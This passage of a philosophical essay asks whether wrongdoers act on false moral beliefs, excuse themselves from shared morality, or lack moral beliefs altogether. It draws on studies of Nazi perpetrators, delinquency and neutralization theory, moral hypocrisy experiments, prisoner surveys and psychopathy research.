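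Arendt's evidence came largely from Eichmann, who was on trial for his life and had good reason to present himself as a dutiful official. The same problem affects most post-war testimony. The Conversationalist (2019) points out that defendants at the Nuremberg trials pleaded ignorance of the atrocities, and nobody could read their minds. The historian David Cesarani has since criticised Arendt for portraying Eichmann as a colourless bureaucrat, and stressed Eichmann's ideological commitments.

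Bettina Stangneth's later book *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* draws on what Eichmann wrote and said in Argentina in the 1950s, including taped conversations with other Nazis and their sympathisers. There he spoke as someone who had fought for his own blood and was a committed enemy of the Jews, and he said he regretted that he hadn't killed all of them. He may have been trying to impress his audience here too. But boasting about mass murder was dangerous for a fugitive, so these statements are harder to dismiss than the ones he made in court.

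If Stangneth is right, Arendt was wrong to think that Eichmann never realised what he was doing. The documents from Argentina are better evidence than the trial that he had a false morality, because a man who regrets leaving a task unfinished probably approves of it. They don't settle the matter, because someone can want his enemies dead without asking whether killing them is morally permissible.

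### The men who did the shooting

Unlike leaders such as Himmler, most of the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had not worked out an ideology. Between 1942 and 1944 they shot around 40,000 Jews and sent as many to the death camps. Before the killing began, their commander, Major Trapp, told them that anyone who didn't want to take part could stay out, and only a few did. The historian Daniel Goldhagen thinks the rest killed because they believed that Jews ought to die. Christopher Browning, also a historian, thinks that only a minority believed this and that pressure from comrades and respect for authority explain why most of the others killed.

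Zangwill, in *Perpetrator Motivation*, goes through what the evidence can show about the men's beliefs:

- **Trapp's offer.** Goldhagen argues that the men would not have obeyed such a weak order unless they approved of it. But authority can work through the wish to please as well as through the fear of punishment, and some men may have made no moral judgment at all.
- **Photographs.** The men look cheerful and proud in the pictures they took, but people who pose for a photograph put on the expression that they think the occasion requires.
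- **Cruelty.** Jewish survivors reported that the killers enjoyed themselves. A person can enjoy what he thinks is wrong, however, so this doesn't show approval.
- **Disgust.** Browning notes that some men felt sickened and depressed. This doesn't show disapproval, because a person can also be sickened by something that he considers his duty.
- **Lack of reflection.** One policeman said after the war that they hadn't thought about it at the time. He might have meant that he had no view, or that it seemed too obvious to need thought. People who hid Jews from the Nazis said much the same about their own actions.

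Zangwill's strongest evidence for Goldhagen's view is that Germans sometimes killed Jews after being ordered to keep them alive, which obedience can't explain. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, two experimenters gave opposite instructions about whether to continue the electric shocks, and every subject stopped. The killers continued even when their only authority told them to stop. Zangwill concludes that the men needed both a belief that the Jews should be got rid of and a respect for authority, which he regards as one of their values rather than just a pressure on them. He may be right, but he concedes that the argument works only if the disobedience was fairly common and the men didn't do it for pleasure or out of habit, assumptions he finds no more than plausible.

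Diaries and letters from the time avoid the problem of courtroom testimony. Pauer-Studer and Velleman examine three men who wrote them. Johann Kremer, a doctor, spent three months at Auschwitz in 1942 and attended 14 gassings, which killed over 10,000 people. He called one of them "the most horrible of all horrors", but he never wrote that it was right or wrong. He was capable of moral outrage. A few months later, after the Nazis turned him down for a university chair because of his views on heredity, he wrote that he could almost be ashamed to be a German.

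Felix Landau volunteered for a unit that carried out mass executions. He wrote that he had little inclination to shoot defenceless people, "even if they are only Jews", and would have preferred honest combat. He then described the shootings as a series of chores, and noted with satisfaction that everyone admired his work. Pauer-Studer and Velleman think that men like Kremer and Landau applied the standards of a profession or a job where they should have applied morality. This describes both men well, but it doesn't show that either believed he was acting rightly, because they may not have asked themselves whether they were.

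Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist serving in Russia, is the only one of the three who argues that the killing was justified. He told his wife that Germany was fighting for its existence in a Jewish war, and that his trouble with the sight of dead people was a weakness he could overcome by practice. He also assured his family that he was not shooting "immoderately". He had a motive to reassure them, and perhaps himself, but he is still the most likely of the three to have sincerely held a false moral belief. He wrote while the killing was going on, to people who couldn't punish him, and he treated his pity as a temptation, much as Huck did.

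### False facts or false morality?

Even if many wrongdoers are sincere, they might be mistaken about the facts rather than about morality, like the bookkeeper who forgot that she had received her bonus. Similarly, LaFollette thinks the usual justifications for atrocities are of an acceptable type but fail because their "factual elements are false". For example, people may defend themselves against a threat, but the Jews were not threatening Germany.

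Pauer-Studer and Velleman also think that the perpetrators' most basic principles could have stayed intact while their picture of the situation and their interpretation of moral ideas went wrong. Doctors at Auschwitz compared choosing prisoners for the gas chambers with triage in war, when a doctor can't treat everyone. But triage is a way of deciding whom to treat first, and it doesn't involve killing the rest. A doctor who sincerely believed in this comparison knew what was happening in the gas chambers, so he was misapplying a sound principle, which is one way of being confused about morality.

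The example of Edwards shows that LaFollette's claim doesn't hold in every case. Even if Edwards accepted that God doesn't exist, and so that nobody has ever offended him, he could still hold the moral principle that anyone who *did* offend an infinitely excellent being would deserve infinite pain.

We can try the same test on Himmler and on a segregationist.

Himmler told the party leaders on 6 October that he had no right to kill Jewish men and then let their children grow up to take revenge on German children and grandchildren. His supposed reason for killing the men rested on his false belief that the Jews were waging war on Germany. But his prediction about the children might have been true of some of them, because he had murdered their fathers. Even if it had been true of all of them, it would still be monstrous to kill a four-year-old because of what she might do in twenty years. So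 his justification depended on a false moral principle as well as a false belief about the war.

Some of his other remarks hardly depend on a factual mistake. He told the SS officers that they must be honest, decent and loyal to people of their own blood and to nobody else. He said that if 10,000 Russian women died digging a tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. He thought the women's suffering didn't count. He didn't claim that they were dangerous or that they couldn't suffer, and no fact about Russia would have proved him wrong.

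The story of a Jewish war also probably did not precede the wish to be rid of the Jews. The regime had driven Jews out of public jobs in 1933 and taken away their citizenship in 1935, long before it could point to Allied bombs. The leaders' belief in the threat seems to have grown along with the policy it was used to justify, just as the vengeful man in Raz's example came to believe that an accident was deliberate. Kretschmer's case is less clear, since he had heard the story from the radio and his superiors. But he wrote that the more he thought about the killing, the more necessary it seemed, and then that he didn't want to think about it any further, which suggests that he had found the answer he needed. The philosopher Barbara Herman holds that people like him had a rich enough culture to question what they were told, though whether this makes them blameworthy is a separate matter.

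LaFollette describes the segregationist's factual error as the belief that African Americans were "sub-human". This belief is partly about biology and partly about how one may treat people. To consider only the biological part, suppose a university official in 1950s Mississippi turns away a black applicant because he thinks black people are less intelligent. Someone then shows him that her marks are better than those of half the white students he has admitted. If he now lets her in, his mistake was about her ability. If he says the races should stay apart anyway, either his moral belief has survived the correction or intelligence was never his real reason.

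The way segregation was practised suggests that intelligence was not the real reason for it. Bus drivers seated passengers by race without testing their intelligence, and white people who would have failed such a test still sat at the front. But the belief in black inferiority was useful because it let white families keep the better schools and jobs without feeling that they had taken them from anyone. That gave adults a motive to believe it and to avoid examining the evidence. A boy who learnt it from his parents may not have had any such motive, even if they did.

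## The view that wrongdoers share ordinary morality and excuse themselves from it

A boy who steals a car may agree with the owner that people should leave each other's property alone, but excuse himself on the grounds that he only wants it for the evening and the owner is probably insured. If most wrongdoers are like him, they share their victims' morality and make an exception for themselves.

### Do delinquents have a morality of their own?

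Sociologists developed this view while debating juvenile delinquency. In *Delinquent Boys* (1955), Albert Cohen described a delinquent subculture among lower-class boys, with a code that contradicted middle-class values point by point. Sykes and Matza's *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) gave four reasons to doubt that delinquents live by such a code.

Sykes and Matza thought that a boy who believed in his crimes would be indignant when arrested, or feel like a martyr, as conscientious objectors did during the two world wars. Some delinquents are indignant, but usually because they had bad luck or because other boys got away with the same thing. Many others seem guilty or ashamed, and Sykes and Matza didn't think this was only an act to placate the authorities. They admitted that much of their evidence came from clinical reports and the impressions of people who dealt with young offenders.

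Delinquents also tend to respect honest people. They may adore a pious mother or a forgiving priest, and they resent it when someone accuses the people close to them, or their sporting heroes, of breaking the law. If their values were the opposite of ordinary morality, they would presumably despise the priest and welcome the accusation.

Delinquents' choice of victims also suggests that they share ordinary morality. They follow maxims such as "don't steal from friends", and one gang of Jewish boys robbed drunks but left Jewish drunks alone. If the boys thought stealing was a virtue, they would not need to reserve it for strangers and people they looked down on.

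Finally, a child can't easily escape the demands of the adults he depends on. His parents probably think crime is wrong even if they commit crimes themselves, and few parents train their children to steal the way Fagin trains his boys in *Oliver Twist*. Sykes and Matza thought it unlikely that a child in this position would completely replace the ordinary rules with a different set.

The argument from guilt is the best of these arguments, although it rests on impressions. The argument from parents shows only that the boy has heard the rules, and Sykes and Matza concede that punishment may just teach him to be more careful. A boy can also admire a priest without thinking that everyone ought to live like one.

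The argument from victims is weaker than it looks, because many moral codes protect some people more than others. Himmler's rule that his officers owed decency only to people of their own blood is little evidence that he secretly accepted ordinary morality. Members of a gang that robs only outsiders might likewise believe that they owe outsiders nothing. So the four arguments make it unlikely that most delinquents approve of crime in general, but delinquents might still have a code that resembles the ordinary one and covers fewer people.

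### Five techniques of neutralization

If delinquents accept the rules, we need some explanation of why they break them. Sykes and Matza start from the fact that few rules hold without exception. Most people think that killing is wrong but that a soldier may shoot at the enemy in battle, and that he must stop if the enemy surrenders. The criminal law has its own exceptions, such as self-defence, necessity and insanity. Sykes and Matza suggest that delinquents extend these exceptions further than a court or most of their neighbours would. They describe five ways of doing this, which they call techniques of neutralization:

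- Denial of responsibility: the boy says that it was an accident, or that unloving parents, bad friends or a slum neighbourhood made him do it.
- Denial of injury: he says that he didn't really hurt anyone. The vandalism was only mischief and the owners can afford the repairs, or he was only borrowing the car.
- Denial of the victim: he admits that he hurt someone but says that the person deserved it. He vandalised the school because a teacher was unfair, or he stole from a shopkeeper who was a crook himself.
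- Condemnation of the condemners: he changes the subject to the people who disapprove of him. The police are corrupt, and the teachers have favourites.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: he says that he did it for his friends or his brother. He lied to the police, for instance, because you never squeal on a friend.

A boy who uses these techniques stays committed to the ordinary rules, but he qualifies them so that his violations become "acceptable" if not "right". Sykes and Matza see him as an apologetic failure rather than a rebel. They allow that many delinquents feel guilty despite the techniques, and that some boys are so cut off from respectable society that they don't need an excuse.

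Whether such a boy is confused about morality depends on the excuse. If he sincerely thinks that taking a car for the evening isn't stealing, he is confused in the same way as a bookkeeper who believes her theft is a loan. If he wrongly thinks that the owner is insured, he is mistaken about insurance. If he only complains about the police, he hasn't yet made a claim about his own act.

Some of Sykes and Matza's examples don't look like exceptions to a true rule. Under denial of the victim, they include assaults on gay men and attacks on members of minorities who had supposedly got "out of place". A boy who beats a man up for being gay may well believe that gay men deserve beatings. That moral belief is false, and in 1957 he could have picked it up from law-abiding adults. Sykes and Matza asked whether delinquents reject their society's morality, and this boy doesn't. But he can still be confused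 about morality, because the morality he shares with his society includes this false belief.

Sykes and Matza say that a delinquent who protects a friend faces a real dilemma, because he believes in both loyalty and obeying the law. If the friend stole a bicycle and would go to a brutal reformatory for it, the boy may be right to keep quiet. In that case he is breaking the law, but he isn't confused about morality and needs no excuse.

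Researchers have since added many techniques to the original five. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, collected 1,251 examples from academic and professional writing and sorted them into four categories. A person can distort the facts, deny that the norm is decisive in his case, blame the circumstances, or blame something in himself, such as a lack of self-control. Each category contains 15 narrower types. When nine academics and practitioners sorted 30 of the examples, they chose the same narrow type as Kaptein and van Helvoort 85% of the time, so the types seem fairly distinct.

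The categories are ordered by how much a person concedes by using them. A manager who reports sales that never happened is a useful example, because criminologists have thought neutralization particularly important in white-collar crime, as Hoekstra, Huisman and van der Schee note in *Catching neutralizations*. If he says the figures are correct, he concedes nothing. If he says every firm rounds up at the end of the quarter, he admits the figures are false. If he says his boss made him do it, he also admits that he broke a rule that applied to him. So a person who blames his boss or his nerves probably accepts the norm, but one who disputes the norm may not. This inference isn't certain, because people under pressure often use several defences at once and don't notice that they conflict.

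The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement overlaps with much of Sykes and Matza's, but it adds a few mechanisms that they didn't list separately. One is comparison with something worse, as when a clerk who pads his expenses by $40 thinks of the director who stole millions. Another is spreading responsibility across a group, so that nine committee members approve something that none of them would have ordered alone. A third is euphemism, which the officials used when they wrote to each other that Jews had been "resettled".

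His most important addition is dehumanization, in which the wrongdoer stops seeing his victim as a person with feelings like his own. Denial of the victim, by contrast, still treats the victim as someone who can deserve things. Dehumanization is harder to reconcile with the idea that wrongdoers share ordinary morality, because someone who really believes that the people he hurts don't count has a false moral belief and doesn't need to make an exception for himself.

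### Does the excuse come before the act or after it?

Wrongdoers make excuses after they act, but Sykes and Matza claim that the excuse often comes first and makes the act possible, because it deflects the disapproval that the wrongdoer would expect from himself and others. On this account, the excuse removes an obstacle but is not the motive. A boy who steals a car and calls it borrowing takes the car because he wants to drive it. If he thinks of the excuse only the next morning, it is evidence of how he lives with the theft, but not of what he believed when he committed it.

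Sykes and Matza could point to the criminologist Donald Cressey, who found that embezzlers told themselves they had "only borrowed the money". But embezzlers looking back may not remember when they first thought of the money as borrowed, and they have an obvious motive to say that they always meant to pay it back.

The criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes proposed a revision of neutralization theory in 2005. They questioned how anyone could neutralize guilt about an act before committing it, and argued that excuses help explain why offenders continue or stop, rather than why they start. They also argued that not all excuses are bad and that offenders can reform without accepting complete responsibility. For example, a man who blames his burglaries on heroin may find it easier to believe that he can live honestly now that he has quit.

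People can excuse a wrong before they commit it. For example, a student can decide on Sunday that an exam is unfair and cheat on it on Monday. Surveys of the same people over time give some evidence of whether this happens often.

Minor (1981), in another paper called *Techniques of Neutralization*, surveyed 478 students twice about which excuses they accepted and which minor offences, such as fighting and smoking marijuana, they had committed. Accepting excuses was linked to offending later, as Sykes and Matza would predict. Minor expected the link mainly among students who had not committed the offence before, since they would have the most inhibition to overcome. But it was stronger among students who had, which fits Maruna and Copes's view better. One problem is that the survey also covered sex outside marriage, and students who accepted excuses for it may simply have thought it wasn't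 wrong.

Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, compared how much young people's attitudes to delinquency change their behaviour with how much their behaviour changes their attitudes. They used data from the New Hampshire Youth Study, which followed 626 young people over time, and controlled for other factors that might affect both. They found some influence in each direction, but behaviour changed attitudes much more. A boy who has shoplifted, for example, has a motive to decide that shoplifting isn't so bad, and apparently many do.

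This result counts against the claim that delinquents usually start with an excuse, though not decisively. A survey of general attitudes to delinquency could easily miss an excuse that a boy thinks up just before a particular theft and forgets within days. Controls are also never complete, so something the researchers didn't measure, such as a new group of friends, could have changed both a boy's behaviour and his attitudes.

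All three works fit a simple cycle. Suppose a boy with a Saturday job takes $20 from the till on impulse. That night he feels bad and tells himself that the manager cheats everyone on their hours. The next Saturday he already has this excuse, and he takes $40. The excuse came after the first theft, so it explains why he kept stealing but not why he started.

By the end of the year he may no longer feel he needs an excuse, because his excuse has turned into a moral belief that anyone may steal from an employer like his. An observer who questioned him then would find that he sincerely believes the thefts are permissible, and might wrongly conclude that he began stealing because of this belief.

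### Do people believe their own excuses?

The boy's excuse could have made him feel better only if he believed it at least a little. Wrongdoers also make excuses they don't believe, to avoid punishment or keep their friends, and these sound much like the ones they do believe. Psychologists have tried to find out how far people fool themselves and how far they are only trying to fool others.

In a series of experiments, Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked participants to divide two tasks between themselves and another person. One task offered a reward, and the other was dull and offered none. Some participants flipped a coin to decide, as a fair person might, but 85% to 90% of them then gave themselves the rewarded task.

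A fair coin would have given the better task to about half of the people who flipped it. If 100 people flip, around 50 will win and have no need to cheat. For 85 to 90 of them to end up with the better task, 35 to 40 of the 50 losers, or at least 70%, must have taken it anyway. Yet the people who flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral and felt less guilty than those who didn't flip.

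Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether people who lost the coin flip cheated because standards of fairness weren't on their minds at that moment, and whether people who won honestly rated themselves so highly that they raised the average for everyone who had flipped. They found no support for either of these less damning explanations.

These results suggest that many people want to look fair while avoiding the sacrifices that fairness requires. They don't show whether the cheats wanted to convince themselves or other people. One person who lost the coin flip may have told himself that it should be the best of three, and believed it. Another may have known what he was doing and called himself moral because an experimenter would read the answer. All of these coin-flip results come from Batson's laboratory, so they are less secure than results that other researchers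 have reproduced.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how easily people defend moral opinions they never expressed. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as whether it is wrong to hide illegal immigrants. The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued to it. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed new versions of the statements. Two of the answers they then had to explain now expressed the opposite of what they had said.

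Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of what participants said. By their ratings, 53% of participants had clearly argued against their own earlier opinion at least once. People with extreme opinions noticed more often, but even they missed about a third of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more often than anyone else.

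One objection is that people may notice the switch and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a computer and then had to explain some choices they hadn't made. Afterwards, participants correctly picked out about 65% of the switches they hadn't mentioned at the time. Some had thought they must have pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the false pictures were part of the experiment. Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, a common sign of surprise.

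This makes the earlier figures look too high, but it is hard to say by how much. In the second experiment, which used faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't mentioned. Hall and colleagues also asked their participants afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and few said yes. People may be better at remembering a photograph they chose than the exact wording of a statement about surveillance.

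The figures for moral opinions, even if roughly right, do not apply to what people have done. The 2025 paper cites an experiment in which researchers asked people about norms they had broken, such as cheating in an exam, and then changed some of their answers. The participants noticed almost every change. So a wrongdoer probably knows what he did. But he can produce a principle on demand that makes it look better, perhaps without noticing that he is doing so.

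A wrongdoer may then come to believe his own excuse. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, repeated the experiment with 140 students and questions about Swedish politics, such as whether the state should take over the running of schools. The students answered on a tablet, which moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Some students only had to confirm their answers, and others also had to explain them. The students corrected only half of the false answers. When they answered the same questions again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but those who had explained them had shifted much further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

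Some of the researchers also worked on the 2012 study, and school administration is a very different subject from theft. Still, the experiment shows how the boy at the till could have acquired his principle. The only arguments these students heard for their new opinions were their own. If explaining a position to a stranger for a minute or two can change someone's mind for a week, months of explaining a theft to oneself could have a larger effect. The result also fits Rebellon's finding that behaviour changes attitudes.

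Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, gave anonymous questionnaires to 85 prisoners in the south of England, aged 18 to 34. Most were in prison for violence or robbery, according to Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*. The prisoners rated themselves above the average person outside prison on eight of nine traits, including honesty, kindness and morality. They rated themselves as average on the ninth, being law-abiding.

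A robber who thinks he is more moral than most people might have an unusual idea of morality, or he might share the usual one and judge himself leniently by it. The ratings are consistent with both explanations. Colorado Probation's *Behind bars but above the bar*, a summary for probation officers, also warns that the sample was small and that the survey's wording may have influenced the answers.

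A follow-up by some of the same researchers is more helpful. In *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (2020), Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues asked another 85 male prisoners, mostly sex offenders, and 67 men from the surrounding area how wrong various crimes were. The prisoners judged most crimes as harshly as the other men did, and theft slightly more harshly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the wrongness of their own crime at 5.86 on average and that of the same crime by other people at 5.99, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked how far their own crime was justified, they gave an average rating of only 2.35 out of 7.

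Very few of these men seem to have had a moral code that approved of what they did. Their excuses were about themselves. They were more likely to admit than to deny guilt and fault, but most denied intending the crime. They also thought their own crimes were less planned, less in character and less likely to be repeated than the typical prisoner's. Surprisingly, they blamed hardship, such as slums and unloving parents, less for their own crimes (2.90 out of 7) than for those of other prisoners (4.17).

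At least half of the prisoners also believed that most people had committed a violent crime, and at least half believed the same about sexual crimes. Among the other men, 27% believed this about violent crimes and 9% about sexual crimes. A man who thinks that most people have done something similar can call his own crime wrong and still consider himself decent by comparison, which may explain the flattering ratings in the earlier study.

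This is better evidence for Sykes and Matza's view than they had themselves, but it is still weak evidence of what these men thought when they committed their crimes. They had since been through a trial and probably many conversations about reform, in which everyone told them that their crimes were wrong. They may have learnt to say so, or come to believe it, only afterwards.

### Telling an excuse from a moral belief

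A wrongdoer's own account doesn't reliably show whether he is making an exception for himself or acting on a principle he would defend for anyone. An observer can look at several other kinds of evidence, but all of them can also mislead.

A person who feels guilty about breaking a rule probably accepts the rule. But a man who grew up in a strict church may still feel guilty about mowing his lawn on a Sunday thirty years after he stopped thinking it was wrong. A lack of guilt is even harder to interpret, because people may feel none either because they think the act was permissible or because they think they had a good excuse. Indignation is more informative, since a conscientious objector tells the court that the law is wrong, whereas someone with an excuse usually asks for leniency. Even so, defendants soon learn which approach gets them a shorter sentence, so what they say in court may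 not reflect what they believe.

Hiding an act from the police is weak evidence that a person thinks it was wrong, since he may only fear punishment. Hiding it from people who share his principles and wouldn't report him is stronger evidence. If two brothers both say there is nothing wrong with cheating on taxes, neither has much reason to lie to the other about his tax return. If one of them does lie, he may be less sure of the principle than he claims, or he may just not want his brother to know what he earns. Openness is also weak evidence that a person thinks his act was acceptable, because a man who doesn't care about right and wrong has no reason to hide it from his friends either.

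People often excuse a wrong by pointing to something about the victim, and if they are sincere, this should affect whom they harm. A boy who steals from a shopkeeper because the man cheats his customers should not steal from the honest grocer next door, even when the grocer isn't looking. If he steals from both, the cheating probably had little to do with it. But if he steals only from the cheat, he may have a general principle about cheats rather than an excuse, or the grocer may be harder to steal from. Boys who never steal from their friends may also refrain partly because their friends know where to find them.

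A moral belief applies to anyone in the same position, so a natural test is to ask a wrongdoer about someone else who did the same thing. If he condemns the other person but excuses himself, he is probably making an exception. But he may instead know of a relevant difference in his own situation, such as a threat he hasn't mentioned.

A wrongdoer's answers can also mislead when he gives the same verdict on his own acts and other people's. Taylor's prisoners judged their own crimes and other people's alike, but the two questions had almost the same wording, and anyone who gave very different answers would have looked like a hypocrite. A tax cheat may forgive other tax cheats because he couldn't condemn them without undermining his own excuse.

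People who make excuses may not always show a double standard. In 2007 the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people were more forgiving of wrongdoing by members of their own group than by outsiders. In 2024 Robertson and colleagues, in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the study with 610 Americans in groups invented for the purpose, and ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. The *Moral Hypocrisy* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as a failed replication.

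The most direct test of an excuse is to take it away and see what the person does. If a boy says he robs the till because the manager doesn't pay staff for all their hours, and he goes on robbing it after the manager starts paying in full, the unpaid hours weren't what allowed him to do it. He may well find a new excuse, such as that the shop overcharges its customers. Someone who replaces each excuse as soon as he loses it is probably not relying on any of them.

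If the boy stops, the excuse may have mattered, but he is also earning more now and needs the money less. A fairer test would remove the excuse and leave the temptation unchanged. Suppose a man takes printer paper home from the office because he thinks all his colleagues do, and then learns that none of them do. The paper is as useful to him as before. If he stops taking it, he probably accepted the rule all along and thought everyone had agreed to ignore it. He may instead have realised that people will know who took any missing paper.

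## The view that some wrongdoers have no moral belief to be wrong about

A thief may not need an excuse to rob the till. He may have no view about whether stealing is wrong, or he may know that it is wrong and not care. He holds no false moral belief in either case, and if he offers a justification, he does so because other people expect one.

### Amoralists and the preferentially wicked

An amoralist understands moral claims but is unmoved by them. One example would be a landlord who keeps his tenants' deposits by inventing damage to the carpets. He knows that people call this wrong, and he can predict which tenants will be angriest, but he feels no guilt. If another landlord did the same to his sister, he would help her get her money back, but he wouldn't resent the other landlord.

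In *Immorality* (1984), the philosopher Ronald Milo described a slightly different wrongdoer, who believes that his act is wrong but does it because he prefers something else to avoiding wrongdoing. Milo called this preferential wickedness. For example, a factory owner might agree that dumping solvent upstream of a village is wrong, but do it because it saves him $200,000 a year. He isn't weak-willed, since he neither struggles against the choice nor regrets it, and he doesn't think the savings make it right.

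The factory owner may care about morality a little. He might refuse to poison the village if it would save him only $200, whereas a complete amoralist would do it to save $2 if he were sure nobody would catch him. But a moral argument would have no effect on either of them, because they don't dispute its conclusion.

### Does a sincere moral judgment have to motivate?

The bookkeeper who knows that people call her theft wrong and doesn't care is an amoralist too. Whether she believes it is wrong depends on how moral judgments connect to motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, internalists hold that a moral judgment motivates by itself, while externalists hold that it does so only in combination with a desire.

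Michael Smith defended a qualified internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994), holding that anyone who judges an act to be right is motivated to do it, unless she is practically irrational. The exception covers cases like a depressed woman who thinks it would be good to see her friends but doesn't want to. Suppose a voter intends to support one party, and a friend convinces her that she ought to support its rival. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for the rival. Smith took this reliable change of motive as evidence that the judgment itself motivates her. Externalists can reply that the new judgment moves her only because a good person already wants to do what is right, and that it would not move someone who lacked that desire.

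If the landlord says "What I'm doing is wrong" and is perfectly calm and rational, Smith has to deny that the landlord has made a moral judgment. The landlord may be insincere, or he may mean only that other people call it wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this second use the "inverted commas" sense of the word.

David Brink, an externalist, objected in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can easily imagine someone who accepts that morality requires something and asks why he should care. The inverted-commas reply also doesn't fit every such person. Suppose the landlord thinks it is wrong to keep even the interest on a deposit, but keeps it anyway. Everyone he knows considers this normal, so when he calls it wrong, he can't be reporting what they call wrong.

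An internalist could say that the landlord is working out what other people's principles imply, as an atheist might correct a Catholic about what the Church forbids. Smith also compared the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who names colours correctly with the help of a machine. Philosophers can still disagree about whether she has fully mastered words like "red". The comparison shows that the landlord's correct answers don't settle whether he makes moral judgments.

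The two sides disagree about whether the landlord has a true moral belief or none, and neither has to say that he has a false one. If he lies to a tenant that the carpet was ruined, the lie is evidence of what he thinks the tenant will accept as a reason, but of very little else about his moral views.

### Psychopaths and the rules of the classroom

Psychopaths are the best candidates for real amoralists. Clinicians usually identify them with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist of traits such as superficial charm, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Psychopaths typically reason normally and know the prevailing rules, but they often break them and show no guilt. They therefore seem to be "walking counterexamples" to internalism, a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from the philosopher Adina Roskies.

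Internalists found an answer in an experiment that the psychologist James Blair published in 1995. He used a test based on Elliot Turiel's research with children, who were asked whether talking in class or hitting a classmate would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other prisoners, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners distinguished the two kinds of act, as most adults do, but the psychopaths treated them alike.

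Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't understand moral wrongness and therefore don't make real moral judgments. Neil Levy argued in 2007 that for a psychopath, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking. Victor Kumar thought this went too far. He took the results to suggest that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments".

If the psychopaths thought that all rules were like parking rules, as Levy's description suggests, they should have said that hitting is fine once the teacher permits it. But Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that they tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. The men, who were prisoners, may have wanted to seem reformed in the hope of release, and thought the strictest answer was the safest. Their insistence that nobody may ever talk in class could therefore reflect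 that hope rather than confusion about morality.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to reduce this problem in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and made them choose between the two categories, so that a prisoner couldn't call everything morally wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, but his IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

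Their sample was much larger than Blair's, and the new method dealt with an obvious flaw in his. But prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse on the task, and a forced choice also makes it easier, as Levy argues. A man who must sort a list of acts into two groups can put the ones that upset people most in the first group without thinking that any of them is wrong.

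This limits what the test can contribute to the dispute between Smith and Brink, because a perfect score is compatible with both of their views. Brink can say that the prisoners who sorted the acts correctly knew which ones were wrong, while Smith can say that they knew which ones other people consider wrong.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong and not care?

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions responded to 21 dilemmas. In some, a person could save several people by impersonal means, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley towards one man. In others, he had to use physical force, such as pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the harms that required physical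 force, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

The psychopaths also did about as well as the others on a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises, not steal and so on. But their emotional reactions looked abnormal in a separate stress test, where their levels of the hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly, whereas the other men's did.

One problem with the inference to "know but don't care" is that the groups were small. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the others. With only 14 psychopaths, gaps of this size could be due to chance, but a real difference could also go undetected.

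The other problem is that Cima and colleagues asked "Would you?" rather than whether it was permissible to push the man. People who know right from wrong and don't care should judge the dilemmas as others do but act differently, so this is the question on which their answers should differ. If the psychopaths answered honestly, the result suggests that they cared as much as the other men. If they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, it shows only that they knew what those answers were.

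*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* better supports the phrase because it separates the two questions. It reports that people with many psychopathic traits differ from others in what they would choose but not in what they judge to be right.

Reviews of the research mostly agree that psychopaths' moral judgments are close to normal. In 2013 Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed studies that used Turiel's test and five others. They tentatively concluded that any deficits are subtle, and that there may be none specific to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the forced-choice study, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant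 relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. Larsen quotes their conclusion that the differences "are by no means robust" and don't fit the popular belief that psychopaths have no moral sense.

An average close to zero could still hide real differences. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that four components of psychopathy were related to people's moral decisions in contrasting ways. If a lack of feeling pushes a man's answers one way and impulsiveness pushes them the other, his total psychopathy score will predict very little.

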